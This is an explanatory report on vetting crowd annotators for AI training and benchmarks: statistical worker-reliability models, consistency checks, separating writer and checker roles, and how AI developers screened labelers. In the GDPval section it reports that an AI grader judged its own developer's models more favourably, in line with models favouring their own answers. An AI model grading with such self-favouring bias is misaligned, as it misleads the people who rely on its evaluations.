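A requester without gold items can still compare workers with each other. The simplest way is to count how often each worker agrees with the majority, but poor workers' answers then count as much as good workers' in determining the majority. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a better method for medical records, where clinicians may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true answer.

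The Dawid–Skene model gives each worker an error table, which lists the chance of each answer for each possible true label. A strict moderator's table might show that she flags 95% of harmful posts but also 30% of safe ones. The difficulty is that the tables require the true labels, and finding the true labels requires the tables. The algorithm starts with a guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

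1. Use the current error tables to calculate how probable each label is for each item.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate every worker's error table, along with how common each label is.

It repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three people judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. According to their current tables, Gita and Hugo each flag 70% of harmful answers and 30% of safe ones. Ines flags only 60% of harmful answers, but almost never flags a safe one (2%). On one answer, Gita and Hugo choose "safe" and Ines chooses "harmful". If half of all answers are harmful, the two possibilities compare as follows:

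harmful: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054

safe: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.0098

The answer is harmful with probability 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.0098), or about 85%, although two of the three people thought it was safe. In the second step, the algorithm counts Ines's flag as 0.85 of a correct flag and 0.15 of a false alarm, and it splits the other two people's judgments in the same way.

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, reduce a two-way error table to a single number. If α is the share of harmful answers a worker flags and β is the share of safe answers they leave alone, the spammer score is

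S = (α + β − 1)^2

A score of 0 means the worker's answers carry no information about the true label, and 1 means they carry full information. Gita and Hugo each score 0.16, and Ines scores 0.34. If 95% of answers are safe, someone who marks everything safe is 95% accurate, but α is 0 and β is 1, so the score is 0. Raykar and Yu designed the score to ignore how common each label is, so it can identify workers whose accuracy is high only because one label is common.

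Someone who gets every answer backwards also scores 1, because the requester can recover the right answers by reversing them. Such a worker may have misread the instructions and clicked the worse answer throughout. So a requester deciding whether to keep a worker should check whether α + β is above or below 1 before squaring. Raykar and Yu's algorithm repeatedly removes spammers and re-estimates the labels from the remaining workers. In their experiments it was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used far fewer annotators.

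These methods assume that, given an item's true label, one worker's errors don't help predict another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this assumption as central to Dawid–Skene. Shared ignorance violates it and can mislead the algorithm just as it misleads a majority vote. If three of five annotators wrongly believe that two medicines are safe to take together, the algorithm may count the correct answers of the other two, both pharmacists, as errors. In Liu, Steyvers and Ihler's price data, all the workers tended to guess too low. Comparing their guesses with one another could not have revealed this bias, but comparing them with a few known prices could have.

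Workers who copy each other cause the same problem, because their agreement can be mistaken for accuracy. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes colluding annotators as a particularly hard case, and some methods are designed to filter them out as outliers.

The answers alone also don't determine which label is which, because the data would look the same if everyone's table were reversed and every true label swapped. *BayesPath* (2026) uses a version of the model for an AI system that views a tissue slide several times and votes on which organ it came from. The algorithm found the system's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without any true labels. But it needed a separate initial estimate for each slide to match the rows of the table to the right organs. For human workers, a majority that is usually right is enough to match the rows to the right labels,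 and so are a few gold items.

These tables are also hard to estimate for workers who have given few answers. Each worker's table has two unknown numbers when there are two labels but 20 on a five-point scale, too many to estimate from 15 answers. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) deals with this overfitting by having workers share one table, or by combining a shared table with individual ones. MACE, another widely used model, relies on a single competence score for each worker, the chance that they give the true answer. The *Crowdsourcing Guide* for Potato, a tool for running annotation projects, includes MACE alongside gold items and attention checks.

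After scoring workers, the requester still has to choose a cutoff. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tests methods that rank annotators and treat a chosen number of the lowest-ranked as spammers. Such a rule removes the same number of people whether or not any of them are guessing, and some of them may hold an honest minority view.

### When there is no right answer

For preference comparisons, a requester can fit a rating to every answer, for example with the Bradley–Terry model, and check each worker's choices against the ratings. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) suggests looking for a positive correlation, because an attentive worker should usually choose the higher-rated answer, and do so more reliably when the gap in ratings is large. A zero or negative correlation may mean that the worker is clicking at random, and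 a negative one may instead mean that the worker has unusual taste.

Many companies have an expert review a sample of each worker's choices, but this works badly when the answers are close. Suppose careful people split 70 to 30 over a pair of answers, and the expert is as likely as anyone else to side with the majority. A careful worker and the expert will agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. A worker who flips a coin will agree 50% of the time. Telling these two workers apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes about 420 checked pairs.

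Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar figure with real data in *How Humans Help LLMs*. On three of the four preference datasets, even an ideal test would require checking 100 to 500 choices per worker. For a worker who makes 1,000 choices a week, an expert would have to redo a large part of them, and the company might as well hire the expert to do the job. On the fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, far fewer checks were enough.

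Their alternative is to show workers some of the same pairs twice and see whether they choose the same answer. If a worker judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses the rest, the chance of a repeated choice is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the share of pairs on which even a careful worker would choose at random the second time. With δ at 0.1, a fully careful worker repeats 95% of choices, someone who is careful half the time repeats about 73%, and a guesser repeats 50%. These differences are much easier to detect than 58% against 50%, and the worker doesn't have to share the expert's taste.

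δ isn't always small, though Liu, Wang and colleagues expect it to be. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to compare pairs of chatbot answers again. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. If these participants were fully careful, δ was about 0.64. But the formula also predicts 68% for people who are careful only 40% of the time on pairs where δ is 0.1, so the repeat rate alone doesn't show whether people were careless or the choices were hard.

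Giving every worker the same repeated questions helps measure their consistency. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collected people's preferences about what a robot should do, repeated the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant. It then gave each person's answers a weight equal to that person's consistency, so the researchers didn't have to choose a cutoff for removal.

Annotators can rate consistently over time even when they disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Their agreement on similarity of meaning was low, at 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. But when they rated a pair again after a long delay, every rating was within one point of the original. That margin is generous, since two random ratings on that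 scale would fall within it 52% of the time, but random raters would be unlikely to do so every time.

The researchers also reversed the order of the responses when they repeated a preference comparison. This catches workers who always click the response on the left, because they contradict themselves when the order changes. It doesn't catch workers who always choose the longer response, whose choices stay the same in either order.

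A worker can also be consistent without understanding the question as the requester meant it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of a person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". That person may repeat every choice and still be judging the wrong quality. Even so, choosing to filter by consistency can change the data substantially. In one analysis, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, though this doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

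Requesters can also ask workers to explain their choices. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators had to explain every preference during training, and a group could move on only if reviewers rated at least 85% of its explanations as medium or high quality. During the main collection, the researchers asked for explanations on 28% of annotations. They removed people who gave two or more poor explanations, pasted in text or appeared to use AI.

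Explanations take time to write and read. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), they averaged about 100 words. Even so, roughly half of the summary statements of preference gave no reason, though annotators could elaborate separately.

A good explanation may not give the real reason for a choice, or even be about the response the person chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people on Prolific to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain why. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. The explanations they wrote were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as much time, so a reviewer checking for effort would probably have accepted them. A written explanation is better evidence that someone read the response shown than that they weighed both responses.

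Some researchers have studied how annotators read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two responses. The researchers interpret the back-and-forth as indecision. A requester who removed workers for this behavior could therefore lose careful ones who had been given the hardest pairs.

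## How can one person be kept out of conflicting roles?

Two roles conflict when doing one makes a person's work in the other less trustworthy, however able and honest that person is. For example, a worker who wrote an answer is the wrong person to check it, even if she answers every gold item correctly. Stricter skill tests don't solve this, so the requester has to record which jobs each person has done and use that record to decide which jobs they may do next.

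### Four conflicts

The most familiar conflict is checking one's own work. Suppose Dmitri used last year's allowance in one of the answers he wrote for the tax project. He believes the figure is right, so he will probably approve the answer if the requester asks him to check it. If she also pays writers a bonus for each approved answer, he has a reason to approve his own answers even when he doubts them.

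A second conflict arises when people judge something after seeing the answer. A requester may want to know whether an explanation helps people answer a question correctly. Someone who has already read the answer key, or the document the question is about, may answer correctly even if the explanation is useless.

Some tasks also need workers who are new to the question. If the requester wants to know how hard a question is for someone who has never seen it, she can ask each person only once. Other tasks allow repetition, and measuring a worker's consistency requires it, because she has to show the worker the same pair of answers twice.

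The last conflict arises when the same people supply both the training data and the test data for a model. Even if each of their judgments is good, the model can do well on the test by picking up their habits. In that case, its score is a poor predictor of how it will do with anyone else.

### Tagging workers before they change roles

With the tags described earlier, a requester can keep writers out of checking in three steps:

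1. When a worker accepts a writing task, her software gives that worker a "writer" tag.
2. The checking task turns away anyone with the tag (on Mechanical Turk, through the comparator "DoesNotExist").
3. She opens the checking task only after the writing task has closed.

Writers can get into the other stage when requesters skip the third step and tag workers on completion. Requesters may skip the step because running both stages at once is faster, and they may tag on completion because a list of people who submitted work is easy to download.

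Suppose Chloe accepts a writing task at 9:00. At 9:20, she opens a checking session, and the platform lets her in because she has no tag yet. She submits her answer at 9:40 and receives the tag, but the platform tests for tags only when someone enters a task, so she stays in the session. The session shows answers as they arrive, and at 9:50 it gives Chloe her own answer to check.

Tagging her at 9:00 would have kept her out of the checking task, but not if she had opened the checking session at 8:50 and started writing afterwards. While the two stages overlap, the requester therefore also needs to tag workers when they enter the checking task and bar anyone with that tag from the writing task. If writing closes before checking opens, one tag is enough.

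Tagging workers when they accept a task also covers people who see the material but give up the task without submitting anything. However, the requester loses a few people who opened the task by mistake and closed it at once.

Opening the stages in order also has a drawback, because no checker can start until the slowest writer finishes. Every version of this rule depends on each person having only one account.

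### Excluding a person or an item

A requester can tag everyone who has written an answer as a "writer" and bar them from checking any answers. Alternatively, the requester can bar writers only from checking their own answers.

The choice between excluding per person and per item matters most in small pools. Suppose the requester has six tax specialists and wants three people to check each answer. If she excludes per person, at most three of the six can write, because a fourth writer would leave only two checkers. If she excludes per item, all six can write, and each answer still has five possible checkers. With 40 workers, either rule leaves enough checkers. She could let ten write and have 30 left to check, or let all 40 write and have 39 possible checkers for each answer.

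Letting workers check any answers except their own requires better software. The rule depends on both the worker and the answer, and a tag describes only the worker. Without such software, the requester would have to create a separate tag for every answer, or record who wrote each one and assign the checks herself.

She also has to decide what counts as an item. Ten questions about one short story share a plot, so a worker who has seen the discussion of one question may be able to answer the others. In that case, it makes sense to treat the whole story as one item.

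*SQuALITY* (2022), a dataset of summaries of long stories, shows why a requester might prefer to exclude workers per item, so that they can review any answers but their own. Four writers each answered the same five questions about a story, then ranked the other three writers' answers. A reviewer has to read the whole story to judge whether an answer is faithful to it, and the writers had already done so. The requester would have had to pay an outside reviewer to read it.

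But those reviewers had reasons to be biased. Each had just answered the same questions and may have favoured answers that resembled her own. Writers also earned bonuses when their answers ranked highly, so each was ranking her rivals. *SQuALITY* paid reviewers more when their rankings agreed with the combined ranking, so they could lose money by marking down a good rival out of spite, but also by honestly disagreeing. Two writers who regularly check each other can also trade favours. Exclusion per person avoids both problems because checkers have no answers of their own in the contest.

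### How often workers would check themselves

If the requester does nothing, how often will a worker end up checking her own answer? Suppose the same people write and check, and each does the same share of both jobs. Worker 1 wrote a given answer with probability s₁, her share of the work. A randomly chosen checker is also Worker 1 with probability s₁, so the chance that she both wrote and checks it is s₁². Adding up over all workers gives

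chance of a self-check = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For 40 workers with equal shares, this is 40 × (1/40)², or 2.5%. Work is rarely spread so evenly. If five of the 40 do 80% of it, each of the five has a share of 16%, and each of the other 35 has about 0.57%. The sum is then 5 × 0.16² + 35 × 0.0057², or about 13%, nearly all of it from the five busiest workers.

If workers catch 70% of the errors in other people's answers but only 10% of those in their own, having 13% of answers checked by their own writers lowers the overall share caught from 70% to about 62%. The additional missed errors are mainly in the answers of the busiest writers, who produce most of the data.

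Real projects can be almost this uneven. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) lists the shares of examples written by the five most productive annotators in three datasets for testing language models. The table shows how often annotators would have checked their own examples if they had done the same share of the checking as of the writing.

| Dataset | Annotators | Self-checks if all had equal shares | Self-checks by the five busiest alone |
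|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 380 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 1.2% | 7.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 0.8% | 9.9% |

The number of people in a pool is a poor guide to the risk that workers will check their own work. CommonsenseQA had more annotators than OpenBookQA but would have had more self-checks, because its five busiest annotators wrote about 70% of the questions.

The formula also assumes that checks go to workers at random. In an open marketplace, someone who has just finished writing is online and looking for similar tasks, so the real rate could well be higher.

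### Finding, fixing and voting

One of the best-known designs for separating roles comes from Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010), in *Soylent*. They built an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent a writer's text to Mechanical Turk workers to shorten or proofread. In their experience, about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks like these were poor. Their remedy, called Find-Fix-Verify, divides the work into three stages. For shortening, it runs as follows:

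- In Find, ten workers mark passages that could be shorter. The software keeps any passage that at least 20% of them mark.
- In Fix, five workers each rewrite the passage. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only that passage.
- In Verify, five new workers see the rewrites and flag those that contain errors or change the meaning. The majority decides which rewrites to remove.

The software bans everyone who took part in Fix from Verify, so that they can't vote for their own rewrites. Find and Fix are separate because workers who can choose what to fix will often choose the easiest thing. One worker, asked to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes, inserted a single character. Sending workers to a particular passage makes them deal with problems they would otherwise leave alone.

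Bernstein and colleagues examined 126 suggested rewrites and found 37 ungrammatical. In the Verify step, workers who had not written the rewrites voted on them, removing 19 of the ungrammatical ones but also 15 grammatical ones. The vote helped, but about 20% of the remaining rewrites were still ungrammatical, down from 29%. In proofreading, 28 of 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical, yet the version that voters chose fixed 29 of the 33 errors the workers had flagged. These results measure the effect of holding a vote. Finding out how much it helped to bar writers from voting would require a comparison with a vote that included them.

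Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average, including $0.38 for Verify. Waiting was a bigger problem. Across the three stages, the median work time was just under two minutes, but the median wait for workers to accept the tasks was 18.5 minutes. To shorten the wait, the software could advance to the next stage after a time limit (20 minutes in the tests) once a minimum number of people had finished. The timing of the tag matters here because a Fix worker may still be writing when Verify opens, and a tag given on completion would not yet be on her account.

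### Reading tests that depend on fresh readers

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had to separate several roles to build *QuALITY*, a test of whether AI models can understand long texts. They hired 22 writers through Upwork, a freelancing site, to read passages of about 5,000 words and write multiple-choice questions about them. They recruited 45 workers from Mechanical Turk to do the checking. Hiring from two sites is a simple way to make it unlikely that the same person does both jobs.

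The Mechanical Turk workers checked the questions in two ways. In the timed check, five people tried to answer each question with only 45 seconds' access to the passage. In the untimed check, three or five people read the whole passage, answered the question and said whether it was clear. If most people failed the timed check, Pang and colleagues put the question in the "hard" half of the dataset.

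All 45 workers could do both kinds of checking, so the order mattered. In each round, the timed check came before the untimed one. Skimming a story for 45 seconds doesn't prevent a worker from reading it properly later, but after a proper read they can no longer show how hard it is to answer from a skim.

The workers became less like newcomers even on new passages. Their accuracy in the timed check rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues think the workers developed better ways of searching the text. A question counted as hard only if most people got it wrong, so the same question might have been hard in the first round and easy in the last. Excluding people from passages they have seen can't prevent this. A requester who needs beginners has to keep recruiting them and pay for new qualification tests each time.

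The question writers had a limited say in the final answer key. Each writer's answer counted as one vote alongside the checkers' votes, but it could never break a tie. The majority overruled the writer on 274 of 7,620 questions, or about 4%. An answer key written by the question writers alone would have kept those errors.

To measure human accuracy, Pang and colleagues had three more annotators answer each question on 20 passages. None of them had annotated that passage before, and their answers didn't count towards the answer key, so nobody was marked against a key they had helped to write. Their majority answer was correct 93.5% of the time.

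GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions published by Rein and colleagues in 2023, separates people partly by subject. An expert writes a question, and another expert in the same field answers it before seeing the writer's answer and explanation. The writer can then revise the question, and a further expert answers the new version. Finally, three experts from other fields try it with full access to the web. Experts in the question's field reached 65% accuracy, while those from other fields reached 34% despite spending more than half an hour per question on average.

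A physicist can serve as an expert on physics questions and as an outsider on chemistry questions, which makes good use of scarce and expensive people. This works only if the fields are far enough apart, since a physicist may know a good deal of physical chemistry.

### Debaters and judges

Role conflicts matter especially in experiments on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two experts argue for different answers, and a judge who lacks their knowledge decides who is right. If the judge already knows the answer, the experiment can't show whether the debate helped.

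*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used separate groups of workers to write arguments and judge them. Fourteen writers from Upwork read stories used in *QuALITY* and argued for either the right or the wrong answer to each question. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer.

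The judges saw the story alone, the story with excerpts the writers had selected, or the story with both excerpts and arguments. Each judge worked under all three conditions, but nobody judged the same question twice. This was essential because judges learned whether they had been right immediately after answering, and would have remembered the answer on a second viewing. The excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

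Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried again in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, adding counter-arguments. They hired writers and judges through separate Upwork advertisements. Judges with only a weak incentive to abstain when unsure answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

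Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same group of 19 people as debaters and judges. They wanted skilled debaters, and 12 of the 19 were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. They separated the roles story by story, as a permanent split would have left few people for either job. The judge of a debate had not read the story, and each person could judge only one question per story, so that nothing learned in one debate could help in another. Participants found out who the others were only after filling in a feedback form.

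In this experiment, debate did help. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

We can't attribute this result to the role design, because Michael and colleagues changed several other things as well. Their judges could question the debaters over several rounds and never had access to the full story, while Parrish's judges could search it themselves. Still, drawing judges and debaters from one pool affects what the 84% means. Michael's judges had also worked as debaters, so they knew from experience how someone defends a wrong answer. Judges without that experience might be easier to fool.

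Six of the 19 participants were also members of the research team, a conflict that a rule about stories does not address. Judges were scored against a fixed answer key, which leaves little room for favouritism in the marking, but a judge who hopes that debate will work might concentrate harder when judging a debate.

### Task authors and graders in GDPval

Separating roles costs more when each task takes an expert most of a day. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work, the tasks took experts about seven hours on average. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people with at least four years' experience in their occupation to write tasks based on their own work and supply a finished example, such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo. Other experts from the same occupations then compared these examples with the models' versions, without being told which was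 which.

Having other people grade the work protects against workers favouring their own. An accountant who compares her own spreadsheet with an AI model's will recognise hers, and she has already decided that it is a good way to do the job. Even with separate graders, the blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

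The earlier stage, in which experts reviewed tasks before any model attempted them, mixed the roles more. The reviewers were mostly task writers whom OpenAI had promoted for doing good work. Each task had at least three reviews, and the last reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. This probably produced better tasks than a simple pass or fail would have. But a reviewer who helps rewrite a task becomes partly its author, and is then less able to judge whether it is clear to someone new.

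Grading was slow too, at more than an hour per comparison, and two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. So OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time. This grader was based on GPT-5 and agreed less with people when it graded capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. An AI judge can therefore have much the same conflict as a person who checks her own work, and it can likewise be replaced, in this case with a judge from a different family of models.

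*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses GDPval to study how much energy AI systems need for valuable work, uses an AI judge for every comparison in its main analysis. It hides each candidate's identity and balances the order of appearance. As a check, it compares judges from three companies, which agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of verdicts.

### Training and testing on the same people

The conflict between training and test data is easy to overlook because developers usually shuffle the dataset and set some examples aside for the test, without separating them by author. If a few people wrote most of the examples, the training and test sets will both contain their work.

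Geva and colleagues tested whether this matters using BERT, one of the strongest language models of its time. They first gave the model the identity of each example's author. Its accuracy rose on all three datasets, from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, though the CommonsenseQA gain could easily have been chance. Knowing who wrote a science question shouldn't help a model answer it, but it can if the author has habits, such as always making the right answer the most detailed one.

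The model could often identify the author without being told. When Geva and colleagues trained it to recognise the five most productive annotators in each dataset, its scores on CommonsenseQA were between 0.76 and 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On MNLI, where the work was spread more evenly among annotators, it scored below 0.5.

They then tested the model on people whose examples were not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five less productive annotators. Accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half of the groups.

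A fall like this could simply mean that the held-out people wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held out the most productive annotators one at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training data. If the questions were just hard, a few more examples should have made little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the model had not learned the person's habits before, but it hardly changed on MNLI. Geva and colleagues recommend that the people who write the test data should not write any of the training data.

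*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) followed this advice in part. Its dataset tests whether a model can tell if a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Mechanical Turk workers wrote sentences to fool a model, and at least two other people checked each one that succeeded. Over three rounds, the model improved and the workers had to find new ways to fool it. Nie and colleagues put some workers' sentences only in the test set, so that they could compare the score on these "exclusive" workers' sentences with the score on the whole test.

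For RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the results were:

| Adversarial NLI data used in training | Accuracy on the whole test | Accuracy on exclusive workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Round 1 | 35.8% | 36.8% |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 43.7% | 41.4% |
| All three rounds | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Before the model had trained on any of the new data, it did about equally well on the whole test and on the exclusive workers' sentences, so those sentences were apparently no harder for it. A gap opened only as it trained on the other workers' data, and reached four points by the end. This is good evidence that part of the model's improvement came from learning about particular workers. The true gap between the exclusive workers' sentences and everyone else's is somewhat larger, because the whole test includes both.

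Four points is much less than the 23 in Geva and colleagues' worst case. *Adversarial NLI* had more than 160,000 training examples, compared with about 5,500 in all of OpenBookQA, and its writers had to keep changing their approach to fool the model. Having the same people write training and test examples seems to do the most damage in small datasets with few writers. The expert datasets of 2026 can easily be like this, since a company may have only a handful of qualified people in a given specialty.

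Complete separation can be hard to arrange with so few people. *QuALITY* settled for "minimal overlap" between the writers of its training and test questions. Some researchers have instead made use of the differences between people. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) gives a model information about individual annotators to improve its predictions.

Workers who compare outputs often supply only clicks, with no writing that a model could learn to recognise. The model can still learn their tastes, which may then affect the results if the same workers test it. For this reason, OpenAI also had InstructGPT rated by people who had supplied none of its training data.

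## How have AI developers and benchmark builders chosen their annotators?

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI trained language models to summarise text and to continue it in a given style, and relied on a vendor, Scale AI, to screen the people who judged the models' writing. Scale AI mixed benchmark items, another name for gold items, into each freelancer's work and kept a running estimate of how reliable that person was. As training changed the model's writing, the benchmark items stopped looking like ordinary ones, and a freelancer could learn to tell them apart.

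The freelance labelers who passed this screening still often disagreed with the researchers. When picking the best of four texts, a researcher and a labeler chose the same one 44% of the time on the style task and 38% of the time on summaries, compared with 25% expected by chance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the labelers preferred summaries that copied passages from the original, and that the trained model also copied heavily. The labelers rated the model's summaries highly, but the researchers thought them fairly poor.

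### Bringing labelers into line with the researchers

Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried to close this gap. They defined a good summary as one they would judge good themselves, and hired labelers because they couldn't make all the comparisons alone. The labelers' job was therefore to judge summaries as the researchers would, whereas in many other projects agreement with the researchers is only a rough sign of quality.

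The researchers recruited labelers through Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. They gave the labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, sent them regular feedback and tracked their agreement with the researchers throughout the project. On a subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance, but the labelers evidently agreed with the researchers about as often as could be expected.

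It is impossible to say how much of this came from choosing the right people and how much from training them. The researchers also switched from gathering judgments while the model was learning to sending out large batches. A requester who copied only their entrance test might get much less agreement.

The 73% agreement rate also limits how high a requester can reasonably set the pass mark on an agreement test. If the test used ordinary comparisons and the pass mark were 90%, most of the research team would probably fail. A high pass mark makes sense only when the researchers themselves agree on the answers.

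### Screened and unscreened labelers for InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. In a four-part screening, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers scored the first two parts by agreement with their own labels, with a cut-off of about 75% on each, and looked for an average of about 6 out of 7 on the written answers. They applied these cut-offs flexibly, and the final choice was partly subjective because candidates assessed themselves in the fourth part.

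This screen selected for writing skill and for agreement with OpenAI's researchers, including on what counts as offensive. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people but don't report how many took the test, so outsiders can't tell how selective it was.

The labelers who produced none of OpenAI's training data came from the same vendors as the screened labelers but took no screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5 points) for the screened labelers. The margins of error are too small to explain the difference.

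The labelers who took no entrance test were still consistent, so such a test may not be what makes labelers consistent. But this doesn't show that the screening did nothing, or did harm. Labelers can agree and still be wrong, and the two groups may not have judged equally difficult pairs. A screen for people who notice subtle offence might even lower agreement, if some of them notice things that others miss. The vendors may also have removed the least careful people before OpenAI hired anyone.

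Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could predict the preferences of people whose data it wasn't trained on. They split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the left-out group's preferences, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. Two labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the models could not have done much better. But all five groups came from the team that supplied the training data, so this experiment can't show how well the reward model would predict the preferences of people who would have failed the screening test.

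### Anthropic's lighter screening

For Anthropic's early assistant, Bai and colleagues (2022) started with workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification and kept those who did the most work. They wrote in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they had not removed anyone for low agreement or used any other direct check on how good a worker's labels were. Chalkidis (2025) quotes this passage in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of AI developers' documentation. Anthropic later also recruited on Upwork.

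Anthropic also kept the instructions loose, mostly letting workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, in the hope that this would make the data more diverse. The screen selected for experience on the platform and willingness to do a lot of the task. That probably excluded people who gave up quickly, but it may have let through people who did a lot of the task by clicking fast without reading.

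Bai and colleagues did check agreement between workers and Anthropic's researchers afterwards, and called the rate of about 63% poor. The table compares agreement in the three projects, corrected for chance by assuming that random picks would fall equally on every option.

| Project | Options to choose from | Researcher and labeler agree | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019, style | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
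| OpenAI 2019, summaries | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI 2020, summaries | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Anthropic 2022, conversations | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

The raw figures exaggerate the improvement between OpenAI's two summary projects, because two people are more likely to agree by chance on a pair than on a set of four. Even after correcting for chance, agreement about tripled. Anthropic's figure is close to those from OpenAI's first project, but Anthropic's conversations could be about anything, which makes agreement harder, so the low figure doesn't by itself mean that its workers were worse.

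Anthropic asked workers to record how strongly they preferred one response, and left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences. This removes comparisons that workers found close, regardless of who made them, but it keeps the answers of a careless worker who claims a strong preference every time.

Others can't easily redo the selection with the published data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the dataset contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Only one person judged each prompt, and the dataset doesn't separate the choices by annotator, so later users can't calculate how often annotators agreed or remove one person's work.

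### Tests of writing and mathematics

Meta tested candidates much more heavily for Llama 2, its 2023 language model. *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) describes four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second covered sensitive topics, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In the third, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26. In the fourth, they answered at least six prompts, and Meta's staff marked the answers by hand.

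Matching 27 of 31 preferences is 87% agreement, well above the 73% agreement among OpenAI's researchers on summaries, so Meta's questions were probably clearer than the average comparison. If so, the third test would have been more useful for identifying people who had misunderstood the guidelines than for predicting how they would decide close cases.

These tests applied to the people who wrote example answers for the model to imitate. Chalkidis points out that Meta doesn't say whether the people who compared answers also had to take the tests. Those people supplied about 1.4 million comparisons, so Meta's account of its screening, the most detailed from any large developer, may not cover most of the human judgments that went into the model.

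Agreement with the researchers comes closer to a test of skill when answers can be right or wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) describes PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of about 800,000 judgments on the individual steps of AI-written solutions to mathematics problems. OpenAI gave every labeler 30 screening questions. In later rounds, it also gave all of them some solutions that its staff had already labeled, to check that they still agreed with the staff. The data files mark both kinds of item, so other researchers can separate them from the ordinary work, and give each labeler an anonymous ID.

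Other developers choose annotators by background. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), which has more than 40,000 comparisons, used specialist annotators for its science, coding and multilingual tasks. A relevant degree or fluency in the language makes it more likely that someone can judge an answer, but it is little evidence of whether they read both answers before choosing.

### What the large developers now disclose

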